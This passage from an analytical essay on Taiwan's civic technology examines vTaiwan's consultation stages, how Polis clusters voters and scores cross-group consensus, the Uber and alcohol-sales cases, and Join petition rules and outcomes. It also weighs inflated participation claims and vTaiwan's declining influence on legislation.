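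There is much less evidence for official programmes. They include the Presidential Hackathon, moda's platform for sharing public code and its "Civic Tech Experimental Field", a scheme for trying out civic projects. Liu and Chiang present these as examples of partnership but do not measure what new abilities volunteers gained. Official recognition brought g0v publicity and access, including the invitation to build vTaiwan, but Lee's account suggests that it also had a political drawback.

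The timing is another reason not to give the state too much credit. By March 2016, before Tang joined the cabinet and before any of these programmes existed, g0v claimed more than 100 projects and 40 hackathons. Its members had already learned to recruit strangers, divide up large tasks and publish working software. In a 2020 talk, *The "Nobody" Movement* (Lee and Balwit, 2020), Lee objected that media coverage of Taiwan concentrates on the government's innovations after Tang took office, even though movements outside government had built the democracy that the coverage praised.

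Taiwan therefore only partly passes the second test. State action let the volunteers do more with public data and, in the case of the masks, made possible something they could not have built alone. The skills, the habits of working together and most of the people came from outside the state, and there is no good evidence that grants, sandboxes or official recognition made them grow faster.

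## How vTaiwan and Polis look for agreement

Most g0v projects improve on something the government already does. vTaiwan let its volunteers decide how to consult the public about a new rule, a job that ministries had kept for themselves. Software called Polis helps them find statements that people with opposing views agree on.

In their 2018 paper, Hsiao and colleagues call the goal "rough consensus", a term internet standards engineers use for broad agreement without a formal vote. The process has changed over the years, and Tang has suggested labelling a diagram of the paper's version "circa 2016". The cases that made vTaiwan famous date from that period.

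### The four stages

g0v's *vTaiwan project (info) page* divides the process into proposal, opinion, reflection and legislation.

| Stage | Who acts | Main tools | What passes to the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Officials bring a problem, and volunteers define the topic and look for the people it affects | Slides, background documents, a list of common questions | A question for the public |
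| Opinion | Anyone who wants to take part | Polis | Statements with support in every group, and statements that divide the groups |
| Reflection | Officials, scholars, companies and others with a stake in the issue | Public meetings with live video and transcripts | Recommendations |
| Legislation | Ministries, and parliament if a law has to change | Ordinary legal drafting | A new rule, or an explanation of why there is none |

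Jaclyn Tsai, the minister who asked for the platform, explained the division of labour in an interview quoted in Liz Barry's article *vTaiwan* (2016). The g0v volunteers decided how the discussion would work. Tsai published the background documents she had on each policy and made sure ministries answered questions within seven days. If people reached agreement online, she regarded the issue as settled. Otherwise, she held a live-streamed meeting, and volunteers posted a full transcript two or three hours later.

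By the summer of 2016, there were usually two meetings. In the first, scholars and officials responded on a live broadcast to the issues people had raised online. A volunteer and an official jointly ran the second, which brought together those with a stake in the outcome.

The last stage depends most on the government's goodwill. According to Barry, the government promised either to act on the points of consensus or to explain, point by point, why it could not yet do so. She calls this "binding consultation", but officials can keep the promise by giving reasons, so it does not bind them to the result. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, adds in a 2022 briefing that the government can refuse to discuss an issue on vTaiwan at all. The volunteers seem to know this, since one set of slides by g0v contributors shows the path from problem to law as a row of arrows with "ideally" written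 underneath.

### From a forum to Polis

vTaiwan did not use Polis at first. Its earliest consultations ran on Discourse, ordinary forum software in which people reply to one another, and each ministry had its own account. The first topic, a new legal form for small companies, drew about 200 suggestions and 20 people who contributed face to face. Three volunteers had to work full-time to moderate the forum, and on average it reached only tens of people per topic.

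A team outside Taiwan had been developing Polis since 2012. CL Kao, one of g0v's founders, introduced it to a group of Taiwanese conference organisers who were stuck in a dispute, and it helped them find points they agreed on. vTaiwan then adopted it. Barry writes that participation grew a hundredfold and gives an average of about 1,000 people per issue, but both figures can be right only if the forum had been drawing about ten people per issue. Even a smaller increase would have been a large gain for a volunteer project. With Polis, the volunteers also no longer needed full-time moderators at the opinion stage.

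At first g0v could not alter Polis, because the tool's developers published its code only later, after working closely with vTaiwan for some time. In these years g0v built up more skill in running consultations than in writing the software behind them.

### How Polis groups people by their votes

Each participant sees one short statement at a time and chooses "agree", "disagree" or "pass". Participants can also add their own statements but cannot reply to other people's. The program never analyses the wording, so it works in any language.

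Polis's designers describe the calculation in *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021). The votes form a table with one row per participant and one column per statement. Agreement counts as 1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Most people vote on only some of the statements, so the program fills each gap with the average of that statement's votes. If three people have voted agree, agree and disagree, someone who never saw the statement gets (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. The program ignores anyone who has cast fewer than seven votes.

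With 100 statements, each person's row is a list of 100 numbers, too many to plot on a page. Polis therefore uses principal component analysis, a standard method for summarising large tables. The method finds the combination of statements on which people differ most, then the combination that accounts for most of the remaining difference. Each person's values on these two combinations give their position on a flat map, where people who voted alike appear close together.

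Filling gaps with averages pulls people who have cast few votes towards the centre of the map. To correct for this, the program multiplies each participant's distance from the centre by √(*C*/*C*ₚ), where *C* is the number of statements and *C*ₚ is the number that person voted on. This doubles the distance for someone who voted on 25 out of 100 statements.

The program then looks for groups on the map using k-means. It places a chosen number of centre points, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of the people assigned to it, and repeats until little changes. Polis tries two, three, four and five groups and keeps the number that gives the clearest separation, judged by how close people are to their own group compared with the others. The display changes only after a new number has come out best four times in a row, because otherwise groups would keep appearing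 and vanishing as votes came in.

### The consensus score

Organisers could simply rank statements by total support, but a large group could then push its favourites to the top against the wishes of a small one. Polis instead offers a score that Small and colleagues call "group-aware consensus", also known as group-informed consensus. For each group, the program estimates the chance that a member agrees with the statement:

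(agreements in the group + 1) / (votes in the group + 2).

It then multiplies all the groups' estimates. The added 1 and 2 matter only when there are few votes. They give a group in which nobody has voted yet an estimate of one half, instead of zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

Suppose that 60 people are in group A and 40 in group B, and that all of them vote on two statements.

| | Agree in A | Agree in B | Total support | Consensus score |
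|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement X | 54 of 60 | 8 of 40 | 62% | 55/62 × 9/42 ≈ 0.19 |
| Statement Y | 36 of 60 | 26 of 40 | 62% | 37/62 × 27/42 ≈ 0.38 |

An opinion poll would report the same result for both statements. Polis gives Y twice the score of X because most people in each group support Y, but most of group B does not support X. Statement X still helps describe the division, since people in A are about four times as likely as people in B to agree with it. Polis uses that ratio, and a test of whether the difference could be due to chance, to pick the statements that best represent each group.

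The multiplication gives every group the same weight, whatever its size. It also lowers scores as the number of groups rises. A statement with 80% support in every group scores about 0.64 if there are two groups and 0.33 if there are five, so scores from different conversations are not comparable.

### The Uber consultation, 2015

Uber arrived in Taiwan in 2013 and soon came into conflict with taxi companies. Two years later, the government brought the issue to vTaiwan as the platform's twelfth topic. In a talk, Tang said the existing process did not work for Uber, because the legitimacy of that process depended on every domestic party turning up and agreeing on a working group. Uber was a foreign company, and many of the people affected were ordinary passengers.

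The volunteers invited taxi drivers, Uber drivers and passengers to a Polis conversation and paid for Facebook advertisements to reach men and women in different parts of the country. The introduction, *UberX 自用車載客* ("UberX: carrying passengers in private cars"), asked participants to begin each statement with "I feel". It said they did not need to reply to anyone else, and that the aim was to find the range of opinions and the common ground, not to count how many people held each view.

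The conversation ran for four weeks in the summer. Published accounts disagree about how many people took part.

| Account | Participants | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| Bertelsmann Stiftung | more than 4,500 | 145 |
| g0v | more than 4,000 | not given |
| Shareable | 3,000 | not given |
| Small and colleagues | close to 2,000, of whom 1,238 remained in the analysis | nearly 200, of which 98 remained |
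| Moats and Tseng | 1,737, who cast 47,539 votes | 196 |

The last row comes from *Sorting a Public?*, Moats and Tseng's critical study of the same conversation. Both academic papers use the voting data and roughly agree, so just under 2,000 is the most reliable count of people who voted. The higher numbers may include people who only visited the page.

Even the version of the table with the most activity was mostly empty. Small and colleagues analysed 1,238 rows and 98 columns, and the 47,539 votes could have filled at most about 39% of those cells. The empty cells were filled with averages.

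At first Polis showed four groups, which soon merged into two, one for Uber and one against. The anti-Uber group worried about public safety, lax regulation and unfair competition. Nishio's *How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan?*, a translated extract from an article by Tang, quotes a statement calling on Taipei's city government to cancel Uber's registration. The pro-Uber group praised the service, thought its drivers were safer and considered it regulated enough already.

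Both groups still wanted fair regulation and compulsory liability insurance, and both saw passenger safety as a priority. The statement that drew the most attention urged the government to use Uber's arrival to make the taxi industry improve, so that taxi passengers and drivers would enjoy the same quality of service. It had 95% support across all groups, according to *We dream of a consensus-based politics* (2019), an article on vTaiwan.

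These results set the agenda for a two-hour public meeting on 27 August 2015. Shareable reports Tang's count of 1,875 people "attending", most of whom presumably watched online, and Uber sent representatives. The government then pledged to adopt four points, as Barry lists them:

- taxis would no longer have to be yellow
- high-end taxis could work through apps, provided that they did not undercut metered fares
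- the apps would have to show the driver's and car's identity, an estimated fare and customers' ratings
- companies would have to report each ride to the finance ministry for tax.

These points are much more specific than the statements that won broad support on Polis. Officials and the people at the meetings evidently worked out most of the detail themselves and used the online vote to identify which subjects were worth discussing.

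The dispute with Uber continued after the pledges. In November 2016, the transport authorities said they would ask Apple and Google to remove Uber's apps from their Taiwanese stores. Uber responded with an open letter urging President Tsai Ing-wen to let the people of Taiwan decide, as Fortune (2016) reported. Uber had taken part in a consultation 15 months earlier.

Taiwan eventually changed its rules. The Bertelsmann Stiftung says a draft bill went to parliament and many of its proposals passed. Moats and Tseng say the transport ministry revised several clauses in the relevant laws and regulations. Tang later described Uber as a taxi fleet registered as a Taiwanese company, and said the older fleets had gained electronic meters and surge pricing, which raises fares when demand is high.

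This outcome fits what both groups had supported, especially equal treatment on registration, insurance and tax. But the government had already been trying to make Uber obey Taiwanese law, and had rejected one of its appeals. There is clearer evidence that the consultation influenced the treatment of taxis, where officials accepted changes that would also help Uber's local competitors.

### Online alcohol sales, 2016

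vTaiwan's second well-known case concerned whether shops could sell alcohol over the internet. The two sides had been deadlocked for six years and, in Barry's words, "yelling at each other across the divide". About 450 people took part. She credits Polis with breaking the deadlock in three to five months and dates the success to March 2016.

Her article is a friendly account in which she thanks Tang and Polis's founder for their help. It does not give the terms of the two sides' agreement or report a change in the law. The case is therefore evidence that the method can restart a stalled argument, which is useful to a ministry but does not settle policy.

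### Who turns up

People choose whether to join a vTaiwan consultation, so participants are likely to care more about the topic and be more comfortable with computers than the average citizen. The Bertelsmann Stiftung says that the process favours educated, technically skilled people, and that this is one reason vTaiwan now deals mostly with digital policy.

The organisers answer that they are looking for the range of opinions, not measuring how common each one is. The consensus score supports this up to a point. If taxi drivers form their own group, that group has as much weight as a passenger group three times its size. But the formula gives no weight to people who don't vote, and if only five taxi drivers vote, Polis will probably place them in a larger group.

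Small and colleagues also defend the Uber figures by saying participation matched or exceeded that of a typical opinion poll. The comparison is misleading because a poll's accuracy depends on how the pollster picks people as well as how many answer. The 95% for the taxi statement describes the people who voted, and nobody can say how close it was to opinion across Taiwan.

### What the organisers control

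The organiser of a Polis conversation writes the opening statements and decides which later ones to show. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) examined how much this matters. He searched the web for published Polis data, found 271 usable conversations from many countries and analysed the 119 that had at least 100 voters and a clear start and end. The median conversation had 332 participants, 128 statements and 10,449 votes, and lasted 11 days.

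Organisers wrote a median of 23 statements before anyone else voted. Gelauff found that 29.4% of votes on these opening statements were disagreements, compared with 17.0% of votes on participants' statements. This is the opposite of the pattern expected if organisers were manufacturing agreement by opening with statements nobody would object to. Small and colleagues defend opening statements because the first visitors need something to vote on, but acknowledge that early statements collect more votes than late ones, which gives the organisers' choice of subjects a lasting advantage.

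Moderators removed about half of the nearly 200 statements submitted about Uber. Small and colleagues say that the moderators took out statements that were unclear, irrelevant or repetitive, and that they were stricter than they would be today because the software could not yet choose which statements to show more often. In the conversations that Gelauff could classify, organisers rejected about 45% of participants' statements.

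If moderators were suppressing unpopular opinions, the rejected statements should have drawn more disagreement than others. Gelauff compared 1,212 rejected statements that had already received at least ten votes with other statements in the same conversations. Agreement with the rejected statements was 9.3 percentage points lower, but mostly because more participants passed on them, and the small increase in disagreement could be due to chance. That pattern fits statements that were confusing or off topic. The comparison leaves out statements that moderators blocked before anyone could vote, where suppression would be hardest to detect. Participants are also not told whether a moderator has accepted their statement.

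Small and colleagues concede that moderation can introduce bias and that Polis relies on "benevolent moderators". In vTaiwan, volunteers controlled the procedure, so a ministry could not quietly delete criticism of itself, but participants had to trust volunteers whom nobody had elected.

### How many groups there are

Polis always looks for between two and five groups. Gelauff recalculated the groups in 112 conversations, using the final votes and Polis's own rules but not the results of earlier calculations. The number of groups changed in 42 of them, rising in 33. He could not reproduce the published groups from the published data, because Polis starts each calculation from the previous one and does not save the steps in between.

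The number of groups can change which statement ranks highest. Suppose group B in the earlier example splits into two groups of 20, and statement Y has 20 supporters in one and 6 in the other. A new statement, Z, has 36 supporters in group A and 12 in each half of B.

| | Score with two groups | Score with three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Statement Y | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Statement Z | 0.36 | 0.21 |

Z now ranks above Y, although nobody has changed a vote. A ministry that acted on the top statement would be relying partly on a software setting.

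Gelauff does not claim that his groups are more accurate than the published ones, and he recommends that organisers do their own analysis after voting closes. He could identify the problem only because the code is public. His dataset is not yet available for others to check. Because the conversations in it come mostly from outside Taiwan, the study is better evidence about the software than about vTaiwan.

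The most popular statements are fairly safe from this problem. If 95% of voters agree with a statement, the other 5% can make up at most half of any group that contains at least a tenth of the voters. The taxi statement would have done well however Polis had divided people. The choice of groups matters much more for statements with 60% or 70% support, and statements on difficult policy questions often fall in that range.

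The groups can also make a public look more divided than it is. On the Uber map, the main division between supporters and opponents accounted for 22% of the variation in votes and the next for 6.2%, so the map left out almost three-quarters of the variation. Moats and Tseng point out that the algorithm cut one broad spread of participants into two groups. A randomised trial by Venkat (2024), which Gelauff cites, compared Polis's summaries with those of other methods in a nationally representative sample. People felt better represented by a method from computational social choice, the study of voting rules and their algorithms, than by Polis.

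### Agreeing on something vague

People who want Uber banned and people who want it left alone can both agree that regulation should be fair, because they have different ideas of fairness. The statement with 95% agreement called for better taxis but did not say whether Uber should be legal. Small and colleagues found that several topics with broad support became divisive when phrased differently. For example, members of the anti-Uber group accepted that taxi services could improve but tended to disagree that taxi drivers had bad manners.

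Agreement is also common on Polis, whatever the subject. In Gelauff's data, 81.7% of statements with at least ten votes from people other than their author drew more agreement than disagreement. One possible cause is the rule that Polis introduced in 2018 for choosing which statement to show next. If two statements have ten votes each and are otherwise alike, the rule gives the one everybody supported 121 times the weight of the one everybody opposed. Statements that are unpopular early therefore get few chances to recover. The Uber and alcohol cases came before this rule, but it makes later claims of consensus harder to interpret.

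*We dream of a consensus-based politics* quotes Tang as saying that after three or four weeks "we always find a shape where most people agree on most of the statements". She meant this as praise, but if the method always finds agreement, finding it in a particular dispute is little evidence that the dispute is close to a solution.

Her stronger argument is that people who learn how much they agree on are better placed to discuss where they differ. Some of the agreement on Uber was also concrete. Liability insurance costs money and a company either has it or does not, so people who supported it were committing to something definite. Organisers could separate this from empty agreement by asking what each popular statement would require a ministry to do, and who would object.

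### Voting without replying

Polis's designers deliberately left out replies. Without them, one angry exchange cannot take over a conversation, and participants who object to a statement can still write an alternative for everyone to vote on. vTaiwan's experience with its forum supports this choice, since three full-time moderators could barely manage a discussion among a few dozen people.

Moats and Tseng think this leaves out something important. They followed the Uber comments day by day and found that the wording, order and voting patterns suggested more varied positions than "for" and "against", and the potential for real dialogue. The algorithm could not detect this because it used only the votes. Their study shows what the final map omitted, but not that a discussion with replies would have reached a better result.

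In an earlier ethnography, a study based on close observation, Yu-Shan Tseng compared vTaiwan with Decide Madrid, Madrid's online participation platform. Yang and Bachmann (2025), in *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms*, cite the ethnography for the view that such platforms decentralise power and make policymaking more pluralistic. Moats and Tseng cite it for the effect of the Uber consultation on the law. Tseng's two studies are compatible, because a consultation can influence a ministry and still give it an oversimplified picture of what people think.

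vTaiwan's defenders reply that Polis was never meant to replace discussion. Roy, Lessig and Tang (2025), in *Conversation Networks*, call the facilitated conversations before and after it "equally vital". Talking beforehand produces better statements, and talking afterwards turns the popular ones into practical proposals. This answers the complaint about replies if the meetings really do change what people think, and if those who attend resemble those who voted.

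Yang and Bachmann have some evidence on the first condition. In December 2024, vTaiwan held a consultation on regulating AI. 104 people voted on Polis, and 44 came to a workshop in Taipei three days after the count. The organisers chose five statements that had divided the online voters. Workshop participants rated each one from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), heard from others with different views and rated it again.

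Between 30% and 53% of them changed their rating, depending on the statement. The largest shift in the average rating that Yang and Bachmann describe was from −0.17 to 0.69, on whether governments should stop AI from reinforcing stereotypes. The average on whether companies should disclose their algorithms and data moved slightly further towards disagreement, from −0.03 to −0.34, but the spread of opinion shrank by a quarter. People remained almost as divided as before on whether to leave AI's effects on industry to the market.

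These results suggest that a meeting, unlike Polis alone, can let people reconsider a divisive statement after hearing the reasons for and against it. But the evidence is weak. Participants chose themselves, not all of them had voted online, and the organisers collected no information on age, sex or background. Yang and Bachmann helped to design the method they were assessing. They warn that people could see the results on a screen as they voted, which may have moved them towards the prevailing opinion. A second group that voted twice by secret ballot, without a discussion in between, would help to show how much of the change came from the arguments.

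## How much the consultations changed government decisions

After the Uber consultation, Taiwan's government promised to adopt four points, but no rule required it to. A consultation's effect on policy depends partly on the government's obligations to participants, and its formal obligations are greater to petitioners on Join than to participants in vTaiwan.

### Four degrees of influence

The public has the least influence when officials listen but may ignore what they hear. It has somewhat more when officials must respond with reasons, more still when the public helps shape a draft before the government has decided, and the most when the result binds the government.

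| Degree | What the government does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Being heard | Lets people speak | A Join petition with too few signatures |
| Being owed an answer | Replies in public, with reasons | A Join petition with 5,000 signatures |
| Shaping a draft | Works on the content with outsiders | The Uber consultation on vTaiwan |
| Binding the government | Carries out the result | A successful referendum |

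vTaiwan has no fixed place on this scale because its influence depends on whether a minister takes part. In January 2020, Gambrell, Tang and Noveck discussed how the process would survive if Tang left office. Tang answered that it needed a minister whose job cut across departments and who was willing to call in the right officials. With such a minister, vTaiwan can shape a draft. Without one, it is a discussion among volunteers.

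Tang describes this minister's role as "binding power", by which she means the power to bring agencies into the discussion and make them respond. On the scale above, that is being owed an answer. A draft Digital Communications Act, which came out of vTaiwan, would have made the minister's promise a legal duty. One clause recognised citizen-led forums on issues involving several ministries and required the cabinet to respond to them. Parliament did not pass the bill. Tang said the reason was technical, because the clause gave the duty to the cabinet while both main parties were promising a separate digital ministry or council. She expected the law creating that body to include the duty instead.

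She also defended the designers' choice to leave the final decision to parliament, which they made so that vTaiwan would not compete with elected representatives. She said the process works best on topics that ministers and legislators know least about. vTaiwan is therefore unlikely to settle the largest political questions, on which parties already have firm positions.

A referendum can bind the government, but it is far harder to get. A campaign needs signatures from 1.5% of the electorate in the last presidential election, according to the rule quoted in International IDEA's *How many signatures are required to start the formal decision making stage*. Taiwan had about 19.5 million eligible voters in 2024, which makes the requirement roughly 290,000 signatures, nearly 60 times Join's threshold. The campaign then has to win the vote.

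### What Join's rules require

The cabinet issued Join's rules by order in July 2015. An English version from Tang's office, the Public Digital Innovation Space (PDIS), includes changes up to April 2018 (PDIS, *Directions for Implementing Online Participation in Public Policy*, 2015). Any citizen or permanent resident can post or support a proposal after confirming a phone number. The National Development Council, which runs Join, normally checks a proposal within three working days. If 5,000 people support it within 60 days, the responsible agencies have two months to reply and can take up to two more if they explain the delay.

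The agencies may accept all or part of the proposal or dismiss it, but they have to post their reasons on the platform. They should contact the person who made the proposal, and they may invite that person to a meeting to explain it. Supporters cannot withdraw their support, and the council archives every proposal, including failed ones. These rules make it hard for a ministry to quietly drop a popular petition, but none of them forces it to change a policy.

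The council can refuse petitions on relations with China, foreign affairs and national defence, on cases before the courts, and on bills that the cabinet has already sent to parliament. Petitions also can't cover the powers of the president, the legislature or local governments. Petitioning stops for 60 days before national elections, and once an agency has replied, nobody may submit the same proposal for six months.

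The government created Join in response to public pressure after the Sunflower occupation, according to *What Predicts Government Responsiveness* (Chen and Huang, 2020). Yet the protesters had occupied parliament over a trade agreement with China, and under these rules the council could have rejected a petition against that agreement. The council does use some discretion. In 2017 it accepted a petition to move Taiwan from China's time zone to that of Japan and South Korea (Taipei Times, 2017).

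Join also covers rules that ministries are already writing. Ministries must post draft laws and regulations there when the cabinet requires at least 60 days of public notice, and later explain whether they adopted the public's comments. For a bill, this explanation may come up to ten working days after the cabinet has sent the text to parliament, which is too late for people to ask the cabinet to reconsider.

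### What the petitions achieved

Chen and Huang studied the 156 petitions that passed the threshold and received a formal reply between September 2015 and December 2018, about four a month. Over this period, agencies took longer to reply but involved people more in preparing the replies. Petitions received better replies when they concerned several agencies, drew on more sources of argument or attracted more public attention.

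This is evidence that officials learned how to answer petitions. It does not show how often petitions changed decisions, because an agency can listen carefully and still refuse. Chang and Wu (2021), in *The Practices of E-Collaborative Policy Involvement in Taiwanese Public Sector*, noted that researchers had rarely examined agencies' reasons for accepting or rejecting proposals.

Results can vary widely between cases. A group of businesswomen wanted to sell menstrual cups, which Taiwan had restricted for years, and their petition gathered 6,100 supporters in two weeks. According to the Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Trailblazers of digital participation*, the petition let them compare Taiwan's law with other countries' and question what the state counted as a medical device. Their request was narrow, few voters cared to defend the rule, and the women knew the product better than most officials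 did.

Two petitions for a shorter working week passed the threshold in 2023, one asking for a three-day weekend and the other for a week of 30 to 35 hours instead of 40 (Taipei Times, 2023). Both entitled their supporters to an answer that summer. By late November 2025, more than 5,700 people had endorsed another proposal, for a four-day week, and the government had until 7 December to reply (Taipei Times, 2025). The labour minister, Hung Sun-han, said his ministry needed to hear from many kinds of businesses and workers. The earlier replies had evidently not settled the matter, but the threshold let campaigners raise it with the government again two years later.

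The number of signatures on a petition does not show how many people object to it. Tang recalled that in the time-zone case, more than 8,000 people signed a petition to switch to Japan's time and another 8,000 signed one to keep the existing time. Both petitions earned a government reply, though their demands were incompatible. Polis would have shown this division at once because it records disagreement as well as support.

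Organised groups also have an advantage. Lin, Wang and Wang (2020), in *影響臺灣電子提案通過成案門檻之因素*, analysed 504 proposals posted on Join in 2016. Few reached the threshold. Proposals backed by an interest group were more likely to reach it, and those that would spread costs widely across the population were less likely. Lin, Wang and Wang had asked whether online petitions might weaken interest groups' hold on the political agenda, and their results suggest that such groups kept their influence on the new platform.

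If a law changes after a group has both petitioned and lobbied for the change, it is difficult to say how much the petition contributed. ECPAT Taiwan, which campaigns against the sexual exploitation of children, worked with several local organisations on a petition for heavier penalties and a law against online grooming, and collected 5,000 signatures in 14 days. INHOPE's *ECPAT Taiwan petitioning for amendment* reports that the group was also lobbying for the change at the time.

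Researchers could get a better estimate by comparing petitions that just reached 5,000 signatures with those that just missed. The two groups should be similar in most other ways, but ministries have to answer only the petitions that reached the threshold. If the demands in that group became policy more often, the duty to reply probably helped. The comparison would be imperfect because well-organised campaigners may make a last push when they see they are close.

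### How large vTaiwan's record is

vTaiwan's admirers often say that it produced 26 pieces of national legislation. Gambrell and Noveck worked at the GovLab, a research group on governance that regularly cited this number, and in the 2020 interview Gambrell asked Tang whether it was still right. She said that it had not changed much, and that a few had moved from draft to being passed by parliament. The 26 therefore included texts that were still drafts years after vTaiwan had discussed them.

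vTaiwan discussed 26 issues, but not all of them led to laws. On cyberbullying, participants decided that Taiwan did not need a law. On electric scooters, the people affected had reached an agreement by January 2020, but there was still no regulation.

A related claim is that most of the issues led to government action. This could be true even if parliament passed few new laws, because "action" might mean a bill, a changed regulation, a trial scheme or a public explanation of why nothing would change. The claim would be informative only if it came with a list of the issues and what the government did about each.

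The number of participants has a similar problem. Noveck's figure in *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?* is more than 200,000 people for the 26 pieces of legislation, an average of about 7,700 each. But just under 2,000 people voted in the best-known consultation, on Uber, and about 450 took part in the one on alcohol sales. At the average of 1,000 per issue that Barry reported, 26 consultations would have drawn 26,000 people, or fewer if some joined more than once. The 200,000 must include people who took part in some looser way than voting, such as by visiting the website.

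Smart Taiwan's *How Civic Technology Can Help Stop a Pandemic*, a copy of a March 2020 *Foreign Affairs* article, makes the largest claim, describing vTaiwan as a platform "on which almost half the country's population participates". The article almost certainly confused vTaiwan with Join. Two months earlier, Tang had told Gambrell and colleagues that Join had received more than 10 million visitors, equal to about 43% of the country's 23 million people.

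People can visit Join without participating in it. Even among registered members, who should be more active than casual visitors, nearly 20% had visited only once and 82% had visited ten times or fewer, according to a survey in the National Development Council's *109 年公共政策網路參與平臺公民參與情形調查報告* (2020). Members were more likely than Taiwanese internet users in general to be aged 20 to 49, to have a degree and to live in one of the big cities.

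Join still reaches many more people than vTaiwan. A single successful petition on Join needs more supporters than voted in vTaiwan's consultation on Uber, and vTaiwan's 2024 consultation on AI drew far fewer people than the Uber vote.

### Why vTaiwan lost influence

Jason Hsu, a former legislator who helped create vTaiwan, told the Daily Beast that nobody had used the platform for a major decision since 2018. He said "legislators don't take it seriously" because the government did not have to adopt its recommendations. His remarks confirmed the long-held fears of Noveck, who had been a prominent admirer of vTaiwan. She concluded that its early success had no lasting impact and did not make public participation a regular part of lawmaking. The activist Wu Min-hsuan has also argued that vTaiwan needs real power.

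Noveck compared vTaiwan with Decide Madrid, the Spanish capital's platform, where residents had submitted 28,000 proposals since 2015 and only one had become policy. The comparison is a little unfair to vTaiwan, which handled a few issues at a time and had officials in the discussion from the start. Her evidence for vTaiwan's decline also comes mostly from Hsu, who did not define a "major decision". But Tang's statements support Hsu's account. If the number of cases had hardly changed by January 2020, vTaiwan had taken on very little new legislation for some time.

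An interviewer put Hsu's criticism to Tang, and PDIS published the transcript. Tang has answered such doubts by pointing out that Join, which vTaiwan inspired, is still very active, and that vTaiwan depends on volunteers, who met less often during the pandemic. She added that Join had become the main way for many people under 18, who cannot vote, to get an issue onto the political agenda.

The pandemic can explain only part of the decline, because it began in 2020, two years after the date Hsu gives. In the interview that January, Tang said that the volunteers were still meeting every Wednesday but had moved on to checking the presidential candidates' claims, examining political advertisements and arranging for supporters of rival candidates to meet in person. Some of these projects were useful, but Tang acknowledged that they were not quite lawmaking.

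Her point about Join is stronger. By then, the participation officers had taken about 60 cases through a process modelled on vTaiwan's, more than twice as many as vTaiwan had handled. Tang said the officers chose two cases a month that involved more than one ministry. Tang described vTaiwan as a research arm that tested methods and Join as the arm that put them into general use. On this view, vTaiwan became less active because it had succeeded, and counting its recent decisions misses most of its influence.

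However, the government adopted only part of the method. In its version, civil servants rather than volunteers choose the cases and mostly run the meetings. Citizens can still start a petition, but they have less control over what happens after it succeeds. This may be a good trade-off, since officials reach more people and can keep a process going without relying on unpaid work. But because officials control this version, Join's success does not answer Hsu's complaint that politicians could ignore a process outside their control.

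There is some evidence that politicians were once less willing to let vTaiwan lapse. After the change of government in May 2016, the cabinet had no digital minister for five months. Tang recalled that several legislators pressed the premier during this period to keep vTaiwan going. She argued that opposition parties always favour open government because they benefit from it, and that this protects processes like vTaiwan when the government changes.

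### Opening up parliament

Parliament ran its own consultation on the Open Parliament Action Plan for 2021–2024, a set of promises to publish more about the legislature's work and digitize its documents. Legislators, parliamentary staff and civic groups wrote the plan together. Liu and Chiang describe a forum of 25 members that met every two weeks. Seven members came from the legislature and 18 from civil society, including six recruited publicly. The forum held at least 21 meetings, wrote two drafts and put the plan out for public review twice, using vTaiwan's discussion site for the online consultation. The final version had 20 commitments.

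Citizen Congress Watch, a group that monitors legislators, worked with officials to produce a single website for the legislature's proceedings and bulletins. The group identified the data that would make parliament easier to follow, and officials made sure that the proposals complied with the law. Civic groups that had relied on protest learned how parliament worked from the inside, and parliamentary staff, who rarely deal with the public, learned what outsiders needed.

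The plan's future was much less secure. It followed the standards of the Open Government Partnership, an international body that Taiwan cannot formally join, so campaigners had no outside commitment to hold parliament to. Liu and Chiang found that a second plan depended entirely on whether the Speaker and other legislators were willing. News organisations paid little attention, and legislators became passive in the later stages. Liu and Chiang considered this a serious obstacle to another plan when their study appeared in December 2024, the last month of the existing one.

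These events test Tang's belief that opposition parties protect open government. In 2020, she cited Han Kuo-yu, the KMT's presidential candidate, as one of the politicians promising to go further than the government. Han became Speaker in February 2024, after his party won the most seats in the legislature. The plan then needed support from him and his colleagues, but legislators were losing interest. Parties may be less willing to support open government when it applies to them.

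Civic groups had more influence over the Open Parliament plan than petitioners on Join have over a ministry's reply, but Join has lasted longer. vTaiwan fits the same pattern, though three cases are too few to establish a rule. Civic groups can shape a draft only with continued effort from politicians, who can lose interest or leave office, while civil servants can keep answering petitions under standing orders.

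### Whether advice is enough

The best argument that advisory influence is enough for co-evolution is that the definition concerns capacity and does not require citizens to control decisions. Officials can learn from a consultation even when they reject its result. Tang says vTaiwan gave career civil servants their first proof that listening to a crowd could save time and reduce their risk. Binding results would have given ministries more reason to stay away and elected legislators good reason to object, since a few hundred self-selected participants have no right to overrule a parliament. Requiring the government to reply avoids this problem and still gives civic groups a written explanation they can check, publicise and challenge.

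Critics can answer that people will not keep developing skills that make no difference. Someone who spends weeks on a consultation that legislators then ignore may not come back, and the government loses a source of advice. Ministries can also accept technical improvements while refusing anything that would reduce their money or power. Both sides might then seem to be learning while the balance of power between them stays the same. Tang comes close to accepting this criticism when she says that "without binding power there really is nothing left" to tools like vTaiwan, though by binding power she means only the power to demand a response.

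The evidence from Taiwan supports part of each argument. The officials who answered petitions improved, and the government's copy of vTaiwan handled more cases than the original. Both are evidence that civic work raised state capacity, which is the first test of co-evolution. There is weaker evidence for the second test, that state action made civic groups more capable. The clearest gains came in the Open Parliament forum, where civic groups had the most say. vTaiwan's volunteers turned to other work as its influence over legislation faded.

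Advisory consultation cannot meet the third test, whether society can still check the state, because a ministry can listen to everyone, publish its reasons and still do what it had planned. Join's rules also exclude relations with China and national defence, where Taiwanese governments may most want to act without public interference.

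## What the government learned to do, and how much it owes to the civic hackers

Taiwan's ministries became better at answering petitions after Join opened, but they could have done so without outside help. The first test of co-evolution is whether the government gained abilities it would have lacked without civic work. Four bodies are most likely to have gained them.

| Body | Began | Who did the work | What it could do | One result |
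|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Digital Innovation Space (PDIS) | 2016, in Tang's office | Tang's colleagues, helped by student interns | Advise, train and support other agencies | Designed the network of participation officers |
| Participation officers | Approved November 2016 | Existing civil servants in 32 ministries | Choose issues and bring ministries and the public together to work on them | New tax-filing software, 2018 |
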